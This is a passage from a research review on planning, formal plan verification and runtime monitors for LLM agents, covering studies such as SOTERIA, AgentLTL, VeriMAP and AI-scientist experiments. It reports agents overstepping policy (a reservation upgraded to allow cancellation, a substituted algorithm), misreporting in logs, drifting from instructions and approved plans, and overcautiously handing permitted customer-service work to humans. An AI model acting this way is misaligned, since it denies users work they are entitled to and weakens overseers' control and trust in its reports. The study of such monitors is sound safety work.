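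In another test, a tool returned an error but a substitute was available. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 42.3 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash often called the broken tool again instead.

Models were worse at stopping when a task was impossible. GPT-5 refused 80 percent of tasks with contradictory requirements, but only 40 percent of those that lacked necessary information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72 and 19 percent, respectively. This favours formal plans, since a guard that checks the row count catches missing records every time, provided someone has thought to include it.

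Sun and colleagues also tested whether better plans lead to better execution. Gemini 3 Pro criticised the plans of three other models, which revised them before starting work. On 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, GPT-4o's share of correct plans rose from 35.0 to 65.5 percent, but its average reward rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. The other models' execution improved by similar or smaller amounts. Revising a plan before execution therefore seems worthwhile, though part of the gain probably reflects Gemini's ability.

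More reflection didn't always help. When six open models reviewed their own whole plans using a list of common errors, correctness rose by 13 to 29 percentage points. When they reviewed their next-step decisions the same way, none of the six improved and most got worse. An agent that reconsiders every step may abandon good steps as well as bad ones.

### Silent failures

Unexpected results are most dangerous when they look normal. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 retail tasks, such as checking the status of a refund, and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full set of tools and has to search for them as it works. Even the shortest solutions need at least five different tools.

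In the harder settings, the benchmark replaces some of the necessary tools. A replacement may return an error message, do a different job, or return a wrong value without warning, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. At least one route to the answer always remains. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 percent of tasks with no tools replaced, around 30 percent with one route left, and 11.4 percent when that route was the longest.

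Silent failures did the most harm. Agents used the wrong value in a later tool call in 42.2 percent of these cases, but never when the failure produced an error message. Checking each result can make a silent failure visible. In the small experiment, the row count exposes a file that loads without an error but is missing 4,000 records.

A visible failure still leaves the agent to find another route, and agents were bad at this. They often had a useful tool in their search results but chose a different one. Prompting them to continue after a wrong answer improved most models by less than five percentage points. Each model tended to fail in its own way:

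| Model | Usual ending of a failed run | Share of failures, no blocking | Share of failures, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Gives up | 77.3% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Submits a wrong value | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Submits a wrong value | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Searches without reaching an answer | 90.8% | 85.1% |

For research, giving up is the safest of these failures, because it doesn't add a false result to the literature. But GPT-5.4 gave up on tasks it could have solved, even though its instructions stated that every task had a solution.

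### When a hypothesis fails

The objection to fixed plans is stronger when results contradict the hypothesis than when a tool breaks, because the agent may then need a different experiment. But agents without a fixed plan often don't change course either.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from chemistry, materials science and related fields. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68 percent of the traces and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 percent. A language model labelled the reasoning. The agents worked in ordinary loops and could change direction at every step. They ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, and newer models may do better.

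The choice of loop accounted for 1.5 percent of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4 percent for the model's reasoning ability. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model can't fix the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because they compared only two similar loops, and neither enforced a plan or kept a separate record of hypotheses.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The original papers' authors reviewed the agent's two papers and rejected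 both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The engineering went well, and the agent's first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. It then rejected its hypotheses based on small or artificial datasets. In the tabular project, it ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours. It never tried a fundamentally different one, although about 110 hours remained before the original deadline. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work, which a reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

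In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. No draft in either project passed the agent's own review step. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, although it could have started again with a fresh subagent.

A fixed plan didn't cause these failures. If anything, the agent abandoned its plan too easily in favor of exploration. It might have done better with a rule, written in advance, for how much data it needed to reject a hypothesis. The set-up may also have discouraged it from admitting failure, since it had to produce a paper.

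The agent also showed instruction drift, following its explicit instructions less and less as the run went on. It acknowledged early on the rules about exploration time but later ignored them. Both of its papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and in one project it never used the paid review it had been told to get. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the drift to compaction, in which software replaces older parts of a full context with a summary. They didn't test this explanation separately, and a software bug also reset the agent's session 14 times in one project and five times in the other.

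Rereading the instructions may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, which read the instructions from a file at every turn. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and again produced no novel result. Two research questions are too few to establish a failure rate, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

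### Fixing each experiment but not the next one

Agents can also commit to one experiment at a time. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study how a simulated four-legged robot learns to avoid obstacles. Before each experiment, agents wrote a card with a prediction and the result that would falsify it. They couldn't change either once the experiment began. Afterwards, they could choose a new direction, within fixed rules about the robot's sensors, its training conditions and the scoring.

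In one series, the first two experiments falsified their hypotheses. The agents investigated why and found that the demonstrations the robot learned from showed no sideways movement in about 8.65 million frames. For the third experiment, they made new demonstrations that included sideways steps and braking. The robot's success rate, weighted towards crowded environments, rose from a reference of 78.7 percent to 91.0 percent. A plan that fixed all three experiments in advance would probably not have included the new demonstrations, because the idea for them came from the first two failures.

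The cards also kept the agents from lowering their standards. One experiment improved the score by 2.6 points, but its card required 3, so the agents recorded the prediction as falsified.

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop with and without outside direction from kkanbu, a program that answers agents' questions using a stored profile of a researcher's preferences. In both versions, about three quarters of the completed experiments falsified their hypotheses. The agents with kkanbu explored more kinds of solution and carried lessons from one project to another. Without it, agents in about seven projects separately discovered the flaw in the demonstrations before one group acted on it. But the best trained robot came from the version without kkanbu.

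The paper concludes that the structure of the loop prevents drift. The experiment can't establish this, because both versions used the cards. The only system without cards available for comparison is an earlier one, which drifted towards small refinements of its best result but also differed in other ways. Different researchers ran the two versions, so the effects of kkanbu are uncertain.

Two other systems record how an agent's beliefs change. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) gave an agent a log that it could add to but not delete from. The agent assigned each hypothesis a probability and had to attach evidence to change it. It could mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In three runs on a materials-science question, an agent that could replan but had no such log never explicitly updated a belief. This comparison is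 a little unfair, since only one agent had a tool for recording beliefs, and it doesn't show whether the log led to better conclusions.

Some evidence suggests that agents do better when they keep a record of their hypotheses, evidence and revisions. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, examined failed attempts to discover hidden scientific laws. In about a quarter of the failures they categorised, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. They built a system that keeps such a record, and it scored higher than the alternatives on three benchmarks with the same limits on experiments, with relative accuracy gains of up to about 20 percent on two of them. But the system also generates four candidate hypotheses at a time and checks its final answer, so the record accounts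 for only part of the improvement.

### Branches and dated amendments

Supporters of fixed plans can reply that a plan may include responses to surprises. People who study human subjects already do this when they preregister a study, which means publicly committing to its hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. According to *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis*, they can register a decision tree that sets out which analysis to use depending on what the data look like. The small experiment could have branches like these:

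```
LOAD:      data = load("records.csv")
           if rows(data) >= 5000: goto BASELINE
           else: goto STOP
BASELINE:  for rate in [0.01, 0.003, 0.001]:
               base = train("baseline", data, seeds=[1,2,3], rate)
               if completed(base) == 3 and accuracy(base, data) >= 0.6:
                   goto MODIFIED
           goto STOP
```

This plan accepts 6,000 records and tries three learning rates, which control how much each update changes the model. The accuracy threshold assumes that guessing would be right half the time. The modified model would get the same three rates to keep the comparison fair. The plan is still fixed and formal because the results only determine which of its branches the software takes.

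Nobody can write a branch for every possible result, though. A plan with five steps and three possible outcomes at each has 3⁵ = 243 routes, although many would merge. Branches work best for ordinary problems such as missing data and failed training, and they would not have led the robot researchers to the flaw in their demonstrations.

For other surprises, the agent can make a dated amendment. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a protocol for a study of attitudes to AI in surgery, specifies a table that will list each planned decision, the change, the reason, and the result of the original analysis. An agent could keep a similar table, and revisions documented this way do not count as drift.

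Committing to a plan may matter even more for agents than for people, because agents can rerun experiments so easily. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes this argument about studies that use AI models as subjects. Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates move towards a number they have just been shown, using 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis. Depending on the combination, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative. A researcher or an agent that chose a combination after seeing the results could therefore report almost any conclusion.

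Researchers disagree about whether an amended plan keeps the benefit of commitment. The debate is about severity, which is roughly how likely a test is to expose a false claim. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues that a deviation can make a test more or less severe, and can make the conclusion more valid. It lists unforeseen events and errors in the plan among the legitimate reasons to deviate, which would cover both the missing records and the useless baseline. Rubin (2025) objects that changes made in response to the data raise the rate of false positives by an unknown amount, so a preregistered procedure that permits them makes severity no easier to judge than one without preregistration.

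Rubin's objection is strongest when the same data prompt the change and test the claim. In the small experiment, the agent repairs the baseline using training data and scores both models once on separate held-out data. The way it chose the repair doesn't change the chance of a false positive in that final test. If the agent changes the metric after seeing the held-out scores, the objection applies in full, even if the agent records the change honestly and dates it.

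The record also has to be complete. According to *Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, researchers seldom follow their preregistered plans perfectly, and they report most deviations unsystematically or not at all. An agent's own account is no more reliable, as Claude Code's log of WM-1 showed. But an agent's amendments are easier to verify, because software can date each one and use the trace to check whether the agent had already opened the held-out file. None of these studies compares agents that must amend their plans this way with agents that improvise, so the case for amendments still rests mainly on statistical reasoning and experience with human research.

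## Can a plan be checked for rule violations before any tool runs?

Software can prove that a formal plan breaks none of its written rules before the agent makes any tool calls. SOTERIA, a framework that combines plan checking with a runtime monitor, had no rule violations in tests on 207 tasks with four language models. That result came mostly from the monitor, which checks each call during the run. Checking the plan beforehand contributed little because agents often deviated from the approved plan.

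### Classical planners

The idea of a plan that obeys rules by construction is decades older than language models. A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. The user describes each action by its preconditions and effects, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The planner uses an action only where its preconditions hold, so its plans can't break the rules in the description.

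*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) connected such a planner to GPT-4. The model translated a problem from English into PDDL, the planner solved it, and the model translated the solution back. On 20 puzzles about restacking blocks, this combination solved 90 percent, while GPT-4 alone solved 30 percent. However, a human expert had to write the rules for each type of problem, and GPT-4 needed an example translation. Without one, the combination solved nothing in any of the seven domains. In one failed translation, GPT-4 made up a condition and left out that one of the blocks was on the table.

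Translating tasks into PDDL, a formal planning language, remained a weak point for some time. The review *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1 percent of the time but described the right problem only 24.8 percent of the time.

Newer models rely less on a classical planner. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks by itself, compared with 234 for the best classical planner. A separate program validated every solution. *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues) argues that all research on planning with language models should validate solutions this way, because otherwise faulty plans can be counted as correct.

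### Turning a policy into formal rules

In SOTERIA, a language model writes the plan and software checks it. For each new domain, a model first reads the policy document and tool descriptions and drafts the rules. Some are tool contracts, which apply to individual calls, and others are policy rules, which apply to the whole sequence of calls.

People then check the drafts against the policy clause by clause and add what is missing, to make sure that every enforceable rule about a state-changing action, such as a cancellation, has a formal version. He and colleagues spent a few hours on this for each of their three benchmarks, which produced 24, 33 and 41 policy rules.

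One of the airline rules requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of a reservation before cancelling it:

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\ \ \exists c' \in \text{NoFlown}:\quad c' \prec c \ \wedge\ c'.\text{rid} = c.\text{rid} \ \wedge\ c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

Every call $c$ that cancels a reservation must come after a call $c'$ that checked the same reservation and returned "true", meaning the customer hasn't used any of the flights. The symbol $\prec$ means "happened before", and $\text{rid}$ is the reservation's number. An agent can't satisfy this rule by checking after the cancellation, by checking a different reservation, or by cancelling after a check that didn't return "true".

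### A cancellation plan that skips a step

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. In a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent must check for used flights and may cancel only if the customer booked within the past 24 hours. The model proposes this plan, adapted here from He and colleagues' example:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(rid)
              goto CHECK_AGE
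CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours_since_booking(resv)
              goto CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24: goto DO_CANCEL
              else: goto NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel(rid)
              goto DONE
```

He and colleagues call a plan of this kind, with guards on its transitions, a guarded transition system. SOTERIA works out what must be true at each state, based on the guards along the way and on what the tool contracts promise about earlier results. It then uses Dafny, an automated theorem prover for programs, to check three properties:

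- **Tool contracts:** every call meets its tool's precondition. Formally, $\Sigma(s) \wedge g \Rightarrow P$, where $\Sigma(s)$ is everything known at state $s$, $g$ is the guard and $P$ is the precondition.
- **Progress:** the plan can't get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and at least one guard must be true whatever the tools return. The guards in `CHECK_RULES` cover every possible number of hours. If they were `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, the plan would get stuck on a booking that is exactly 24 hours old, and Dafny would reject it.
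- **Policy compliance:** every path through the plan obeys every policy rule. SOTERIA adds a log of calls, arguments and results to the version that Dafny analyses, and requires the rules to hold for that log wherever the plan can end.

The plan fails on policy compliance. On the path to `DONE`, the log contains a cancellation but no check for used flights, so the call $c'$ that the rule demands doesn't exist. (The path to `NOT_PERMITTED` is fine because it contains no cancellation.) SOTERIA tells the model which rule failed, and the model can repair the plan by adding a state:

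```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(rid)
              goto CHECK_FLOWN
CHECK_FLOWN:  ok = no_flown(rid)
              if ok: goto CHECK_AGE
              else: goto NOT_PERMITTED
```

The proof needs both the call and the guard `if ok`. Without the guard, Dafny would have to cover the case where the answer is "false", and the proof would fail again.

The model gets up to eight retries, each with a description of what went wrong. If no plan passes every check by then, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified one and adds the unproved rules to the agent's instructions as warnings.

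Long plans are hard for models to get completely right, so SOTERIA keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures. The main plan can call a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and Dafny needs only the sub-plan's contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed every check with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. The typical plan also shrank from 11 states to 8. Eight states is short for a research plan, but Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems generally handle only 5 to 30 actions.

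### The same check for an experiment

In SOTERIA's form, the small experiment's same-inputs rule could be a condition on the scoring step:

$$\begin{aligned}\forall s \in \text{Score}\ \ \exists b, m \in \text{Train}:\quad & b \prec s \ \wedge\ m \prec s \\ \wedge\ & s.\text{base} = b.\text{result} \ \wedge\ s.\text{mod} = m.\text{result} \\ \wedge\ & b.\text{data} = m.\text{data} \ \wedge\ b.\text{seeds} = m.\text{seeds}\end{aligned}$$

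Whenever the agent scores two models, they must come from two earlier training calls, $b$ and $m$, that used the same data and seeds. The middle line connects the scores to those calls. Without it, an agent could train a matched pair of models and then score a different pair.

The original plan passes because both training calls use `data` and the seeds 1, 2 and 3. Now suppose the agent adds a fallback in case the modified model runs out of memory:

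```
MODIFIED:  mod = train("modified", data, seeds=[1,2,3])
           if completed(mod) == 3: goto SCORE
           else: goto SMALLER
SMALLER:   small = first_rows(data, 1000)
           mod = train("modified", small, seeds=[1,2,3])
           if completed(mod) == 3: goto SCORE
           else: goto STOP
```

On the path through `SMALLER`, the baseline has trained on 10,000 records and the modified model on 1,000. Dafny would reject the plan even though the fallback might never run. The agent could repair it by retraining the baseline on the smaller dataset.

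A runtime monitor with the same rule would also prevent the unfair comparison, but only at the scoring step, after both models had finished training. When each run takes days, finding the problem in the plan saves a lot of time and money.

Checking the plan also helps with rules about what the agent must do later. One of SOTERIA's rules requires an agent that writes a file to read it back. When the agent writes the file, a monitor can't determine whether the agent will read it back, but Dafny can confirm that every path in the plan includes that step. A similar rule for research could require every completed training run to appear in the final report, so that the agent can't plan to leave out the disappointing ones.

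SOTERIA assumes that plans contain no loops, which is awkward for research. An agent testing several learning rates has to write out each attempt as separate states. It also can't debug in the usual way, by changing the code until it works, unless it limits the number of attempts in advance.

SOTERIA also assumes the tool contracts are accurate. If `train` runs a script the agent wrote, and the script drops 9,000 records without reporting it, the two calls still have identical arguments and the proof still succeeds. In the WM-1 project, Claude Code replaced the planned algorithm inside a script of this kind.

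### Results on 207 tasks

He et al. tested SOTERIA on 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and a command line. They compared it with four alternatives, all of which gave the agent the policy in English. One had no enforcement. Another, NeMo Guardrails, uses a language model to judge each proposed call. The other two, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, check calls against formal rules as the agent works.

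In the table, "completed" means the final result was right, and "clean" means the agent also broke no rules. SOTERIA had no violations, so its two figures are the same. Costs are in dollars per task.

| Benchmark and model | Completed, no enforcement | Clean, best alternative | Clean, SOTERIA | Cost, no enforcement | Cost, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0.031 | 0.125 |
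| Airline, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% | 0.020 | 0.134 |
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 0.076 | 0.132 |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 0.318 | 0.796 |
| Shop, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 0.036 | 0.154 |
| Shop, Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 0.031 | 0.132 |
| Shop, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 0.074 | 0.195 |
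| Shop, Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 0.370 | 0.640 |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 16.3% | 0.212 | 0.037 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% | 0.341 | 0.083 |
| Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | 0.972 | 0.431 |

SOTERIA had the highest clean success in every row, averaging 1.7 times that of the best alternative. Its conformance was always 100 percent, and no alternative exceeded 93 percent.

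The largest gain was for Opus on the shop tasks, partly because Opus was too cautious without a plan. It often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57 percent of the tasks that required one, compared with 100 percent under SOTERIA. He et al. attribute the improvement to the plan, which specifies what change to make and when. An unverified plan might have had much the same effect.

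On the customer-service tasks, SOTERIA cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as no enforcement because the model writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and SOTERIA was cheaper than no enforcement on them for all four models. Most research projects would probably be closer to Toolathlon in the number of plans they need.

These figures come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. SOTERIA's clean success averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec's 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals, so SOTERIA's lead may be small for this model. The difference in violations was much clearer, with none in any SOTERIA run and an average of 4.4 per AgentSpec run.

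### How much did checking the plan contribute?

He and colleagues also added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks. The row without a plan comes from their main test.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: completed | Clean | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: completed | Clean | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 48% | 34% | 29 | 52% | 28% | 25 |
| Unverified plan | 54% | 44% | 13 | 58% | 32% | 27 |
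| Add verification | 56% | 46% | 10 | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Add sub-plans | 54% | 50% | 12 | 62% | 38% | 22 |
| Add runtime monitor | 60% | 60% | 0 | 62% | 62% | 0 |

Verification cut violations only from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini. It raised clean success by two points for GPT-5.4-mini, or one task out of 50, and left it unchanged for Gemini. For GPT-5.4-mini, having a plan prevented many more violations than verifying it did. Violations disappeared only with the monitor.

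The main reason is probably that the agents didn't follow their plans. Dafny checks the plan, but a language model carries it out, and without the monitor nothing forces the model to follow the plan. Oota and colleagues also found that agents often depart even from plans they wrote themselves.

The violations could also have come from plans that never passed every check. This seems unlikely to explain much of GPT-5.4-mini's rule-breaking, since only three of 68 plans were unverified with the sub-plan library, but the agent broke rules 12 times.

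With the monitor, the Gemini agent completed as many tasks as before, but the share of tasks it completed without breaking rules rose from 38 to 62 percent.

The experiment didn't test the monitor with an unverified plan or with no plan, so it doesn't show how much verification adds to the monitor. He and colleagues may well be right that a verified plan helps an agent recover after the monitor blocks a call, because the plan contains a permitted alternative. Verification would probably matter more in SOTERIA's strict mode, where the agent can't leave the plan, but these tests didn't use that mode.

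Another option, used in *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), is to verify the monitor instead of the plan. According to Dantas and colleagues, the system writes a policy as code, proves that the policy meets the safety requirements, and then uses it to filter the agent's actions. The proof covers the software that controls the agent, so it applies whether or not the agent follows a plan.

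### How much the perfect conformance score means

SOTERIA's 100 percent conformance is partly true by definition, because He and colleagues measured violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces. The score confirms that the monitor works, but not that the rules match the airline's policy.

An example from He et al. suggests that an agent could satisfy a formal rule and still violate the policy it is meant to enforce. An agent running without enforcement upgraded a reservation to business class, which the airline lets customers cancel, and then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their formal rule accepts any reservation that is in business class when the agent looks it up, so an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, checked for used flights and then cancelled would apparently satisfy the rule.

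He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Fixing a wrong rule is reasonable, but the final rules then partly reflect the test tasks, as a model does if its developer adjusts it after seeing the held-out data. A better test would freeze the rules and then try them on new tasks.

The two Claude models completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with SOTERIA than without enforcement. Opus went from 13 of the 43 tasks to 8, and Haiku from 7 to 4. Their clean success still rose because most of the tasks they had completed without enforcement involved a violation.

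Whether this is an improvement depends on the rules. Many of Toolathlon's rules are good working habits, such as listing a folder's contents before writing to it, and an agent can break them and still produce the right file. For tasks with rules like these, you might reasonably prefer the version that completes more tasks. But breaking the held-out rule in an experiment undermines the result.

### Translating a plan from English

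SOTERIA's plans are formal from the start. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with plans written in English. A language model translates each plan into a Kripke structure, which is a set of states, the facts that hold in each, and the possible transitions between them. The model also writes the goal in temporal logic, typically as $\mathsf{F}\,\text{goal}$, meaning that the plan eventually reaches the goal. The program NuSMV then checks whether the structure satisfies the formula.

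The test used a simplified version of PlanBench, where the task is to decide whether a plan is valid. For comparison, the models also answered directly, without any formal step.

| Model | Accuracy with formal check | Cases with no verdict | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.06% | 34.61% | 80.37% |
| GPT-5 | 95.89% | 6.87% | 99.59% |

Both models did better without the formal check. The accuracy figures understate the gap because they leave out cases where the translation was unusable. If those count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with the formal check drops to about 89 percent. Most of its wrong verdicts were rejections of valid plans, and the formal check took about three times as long as asking the model directly.

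Ramani and colleagues argue that the formal check is still valuable because it provides a guarantee that a model's opinion doesn't. But the guarantee applies to the translated plan, and they found cases where GPT-5's translation passed even though it didn't fully match the original. On this benchmark, translating the plan introduced more errors than it removed.

This result doesn't count much against SOTERIA, where the agent receives the same formal plan that Dafny checks. PlanBench's problems are also small and have clear rules, so it's risky to conclude that asking a model is generally good enough. In *VerAct*, Nguyen found that having models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41 percent, mostly because the models confused the order of events or got the arithmetic wrong.

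### Writing the checks into the plan

Some requirements can't be proved in advance because they concern results that don't exist yet. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriMAP, a system whose planning model divides a task into subtasks and writes tests for each result. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a language model acting as a judge. If any test fails, the agent tries the subtask again, up to three times by default. If the tests still fail, the planner writes a new plan.

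VeriMAP's tests run after each subtask, so they can catch a bad result but can't prevent a harmful tool call. Its plans also aren't fixed, since the planner revises them after failures.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the tests with an olympiad problem, which asks whether there is a value of $x$ that never solves

$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$$

whatever the value of $a$. The agent rearranged the equation to isolate $a$, saw that the denominator is zero at $x = 2$ and $x = -2$, and gave both as answers. But at $x = -2$ everything in the equation cancels, so it holds for every $a$. A general-purpose verifier accepted the wrong answer. VeriMAP's planner had written a test that substitutes each answer into the original equation, which exposed the mistake, and the agent corrected it.

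VeriMAP had the highest accuracy on all five datasets Xu and colleagues tested when GPT-4.1 was the planner and the weaker GPT-4o mini did the subtasks. It beat GPT-4.1 in an ordinary ReAct loop by 9.8 points on questions that require several searches, but by only 0.4 points on olympiad problems. Results with other planners were mixed. With o3, VeriMAP scored 9.8 points higher than a ReAct loop on olympiad problems, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it scored 19.8 points lower on the search questions.

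The tests also missed many errors. With GPT-4.1 as the planner, VeriMAP got 58.8 percent of the olympiad problems wrong, and wrong answers that passed the tests apparently account for 55.4 of those 58.8 percentage points. This slightly overstates the tests' weakness, because VeriMAP retries answers that fail, so the wrong answers left at the end are mostly ones that passed. On a set of hard programming tasks, the tests also rejected correct work in 21.6 percent of cases.

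Tests like these would suit the parts of an experiment where a correct result can be described in advance, such as three completed training runs or an accuracy above chance. A proposed answer to an olympiad problem can be checked by substituting it into the equation, even when the correct answer isn't known beforehand, but there is no equally simple way to test whether a surprising experimental result is real.

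## What does checking each tool call during the run achieve?

A runtime monitor can stop an agent from breaking any rule that software can check when the call is made, but it is much less reliable at making the agent succeed. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked rule-breaking calls by seven models, five followed their procedures more closely, but five also gave fewer correct answers. Monitors have helped most when a bad call would otherwise have ruined the task without producing an error.

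### Scoring a trace

AgentLTL, the framework that Elkoussy and Perez built, uses one set of rules both to score finished runs and to block calls during a run. Each rule has a weight $w_i$, and the compliance score is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules the trace satisfies:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{violated}} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

The rules come in six layers. This table gives the weight of each layer and an example for the small experiment, assuming that each model has its own training tool:

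| Layer | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | 2 | The file has 10,000 records, so the agent trains the baseline and never calls `stop` |
| Arguments stated in the task | 1.5 | `load` gets the file name "records.csv" |
| Overall order | 4 | `load`, `train_baseline`, `train_modified`, `score`, `report` |
| Order of a pair | 3 | `train_baseline` comes before `train_modified` |
| Number of calls | 3 | The agent calls each training tool once |
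| Exact arguments | 1 | `train_modified` gets the whole dataset that `load` returned |

The weights add up to 14.5. Suppose the agent runs out of memory and trains the modified model on only 1,000 records. It breaks only the last rule, so it scores 1 − 1/14.5, or about 0.93. If it instead uses all the data but trains the modified model before the baseline, it breaks both order rules and scores 1 − 7/14.5, or about 0.52. The first run scores higher even though its comparison is worthless and the second run's is sound.

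Elkoussy and Perez reasonably gave exact arguments a low weight, because one arithmetic mistake can make every later argument wrong and they didn't want it to ruin the score of an agent that otherwise followed the procedure. But a laboratory would need different weights, or would do better to treat the same-inputs rule as pass or fail.

### Rules that need the whole run

A monitor should block a call only if the violation is already certain. In AgentLTL, a rule $\kappa$ is enforceable during the run if some partial trace breaks it whatever happens next:

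$$\exists \tau_{\text{pre}}\ \ \forall \tau_{\text{ext}}:\quad \tau_{\text{pre}} \cdot \tau_{\text{ext}} \not\models \kappa$$

Here $\tau_{\text{pre}}$ is the trace so far, $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ is any continuation, and $\not\models$ means "does not satisfy". The held-out rule is enforceable because once the agent has opened the held-out file too early, no later call can undo the violation.

A rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation can't be enforced during the run, because even after 40 calls without a citation, the 41st could still be a citation. AgentLTL therefore checks such rules only at the end of the run, when it can record a violation but not prevent it.

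A developer can sometimes avoid this by adding a deadline. If a citation must follow within ten calls of the search, the monitor can check for it after ten calls. The developer can also attach the rule to the agent's last action. If the agent has to call `report` to finish, the monitor can block that call while any search lacks a citation, or while the trace contains only two of the three planned training runs.

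### What blocking did to seven models

Elkoussy and Perez tested enforcement on twelve procedures built from loops, branches and lists. In one, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and passes the results to a third tool that adds them up. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so an agent can't guess the procedure from the names. The tasks require 2 to 50 tool calls.

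Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings:

- **No enforcement:** software scores the run after it ends.
- **Block and warn:** a violating call doesn't run, and the agent gets a warning. If the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, it goes through.
- **Block and stop:** a violating call doesn't run, and the whole run ends after three violations of the same rule.

In each cell of the table, the numbers are for no enforcement, block and warn, and block and stop, in that order.

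| Model | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 / 0.72 / 0.62 | 33% / 30% / 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 / 0.96 / 0.88 | 51% / 91% / 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 / 0.83 / 0.80 | 43% / 40% / 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 / 0.87 / 0.53 | 56% / 79% / 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.94 | 99% / 84% / 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 / 0.82 / 0.74 | 94% / 71% / 64% |
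| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 / 0.89 / 0.72 | 83% / 77% / 60% |

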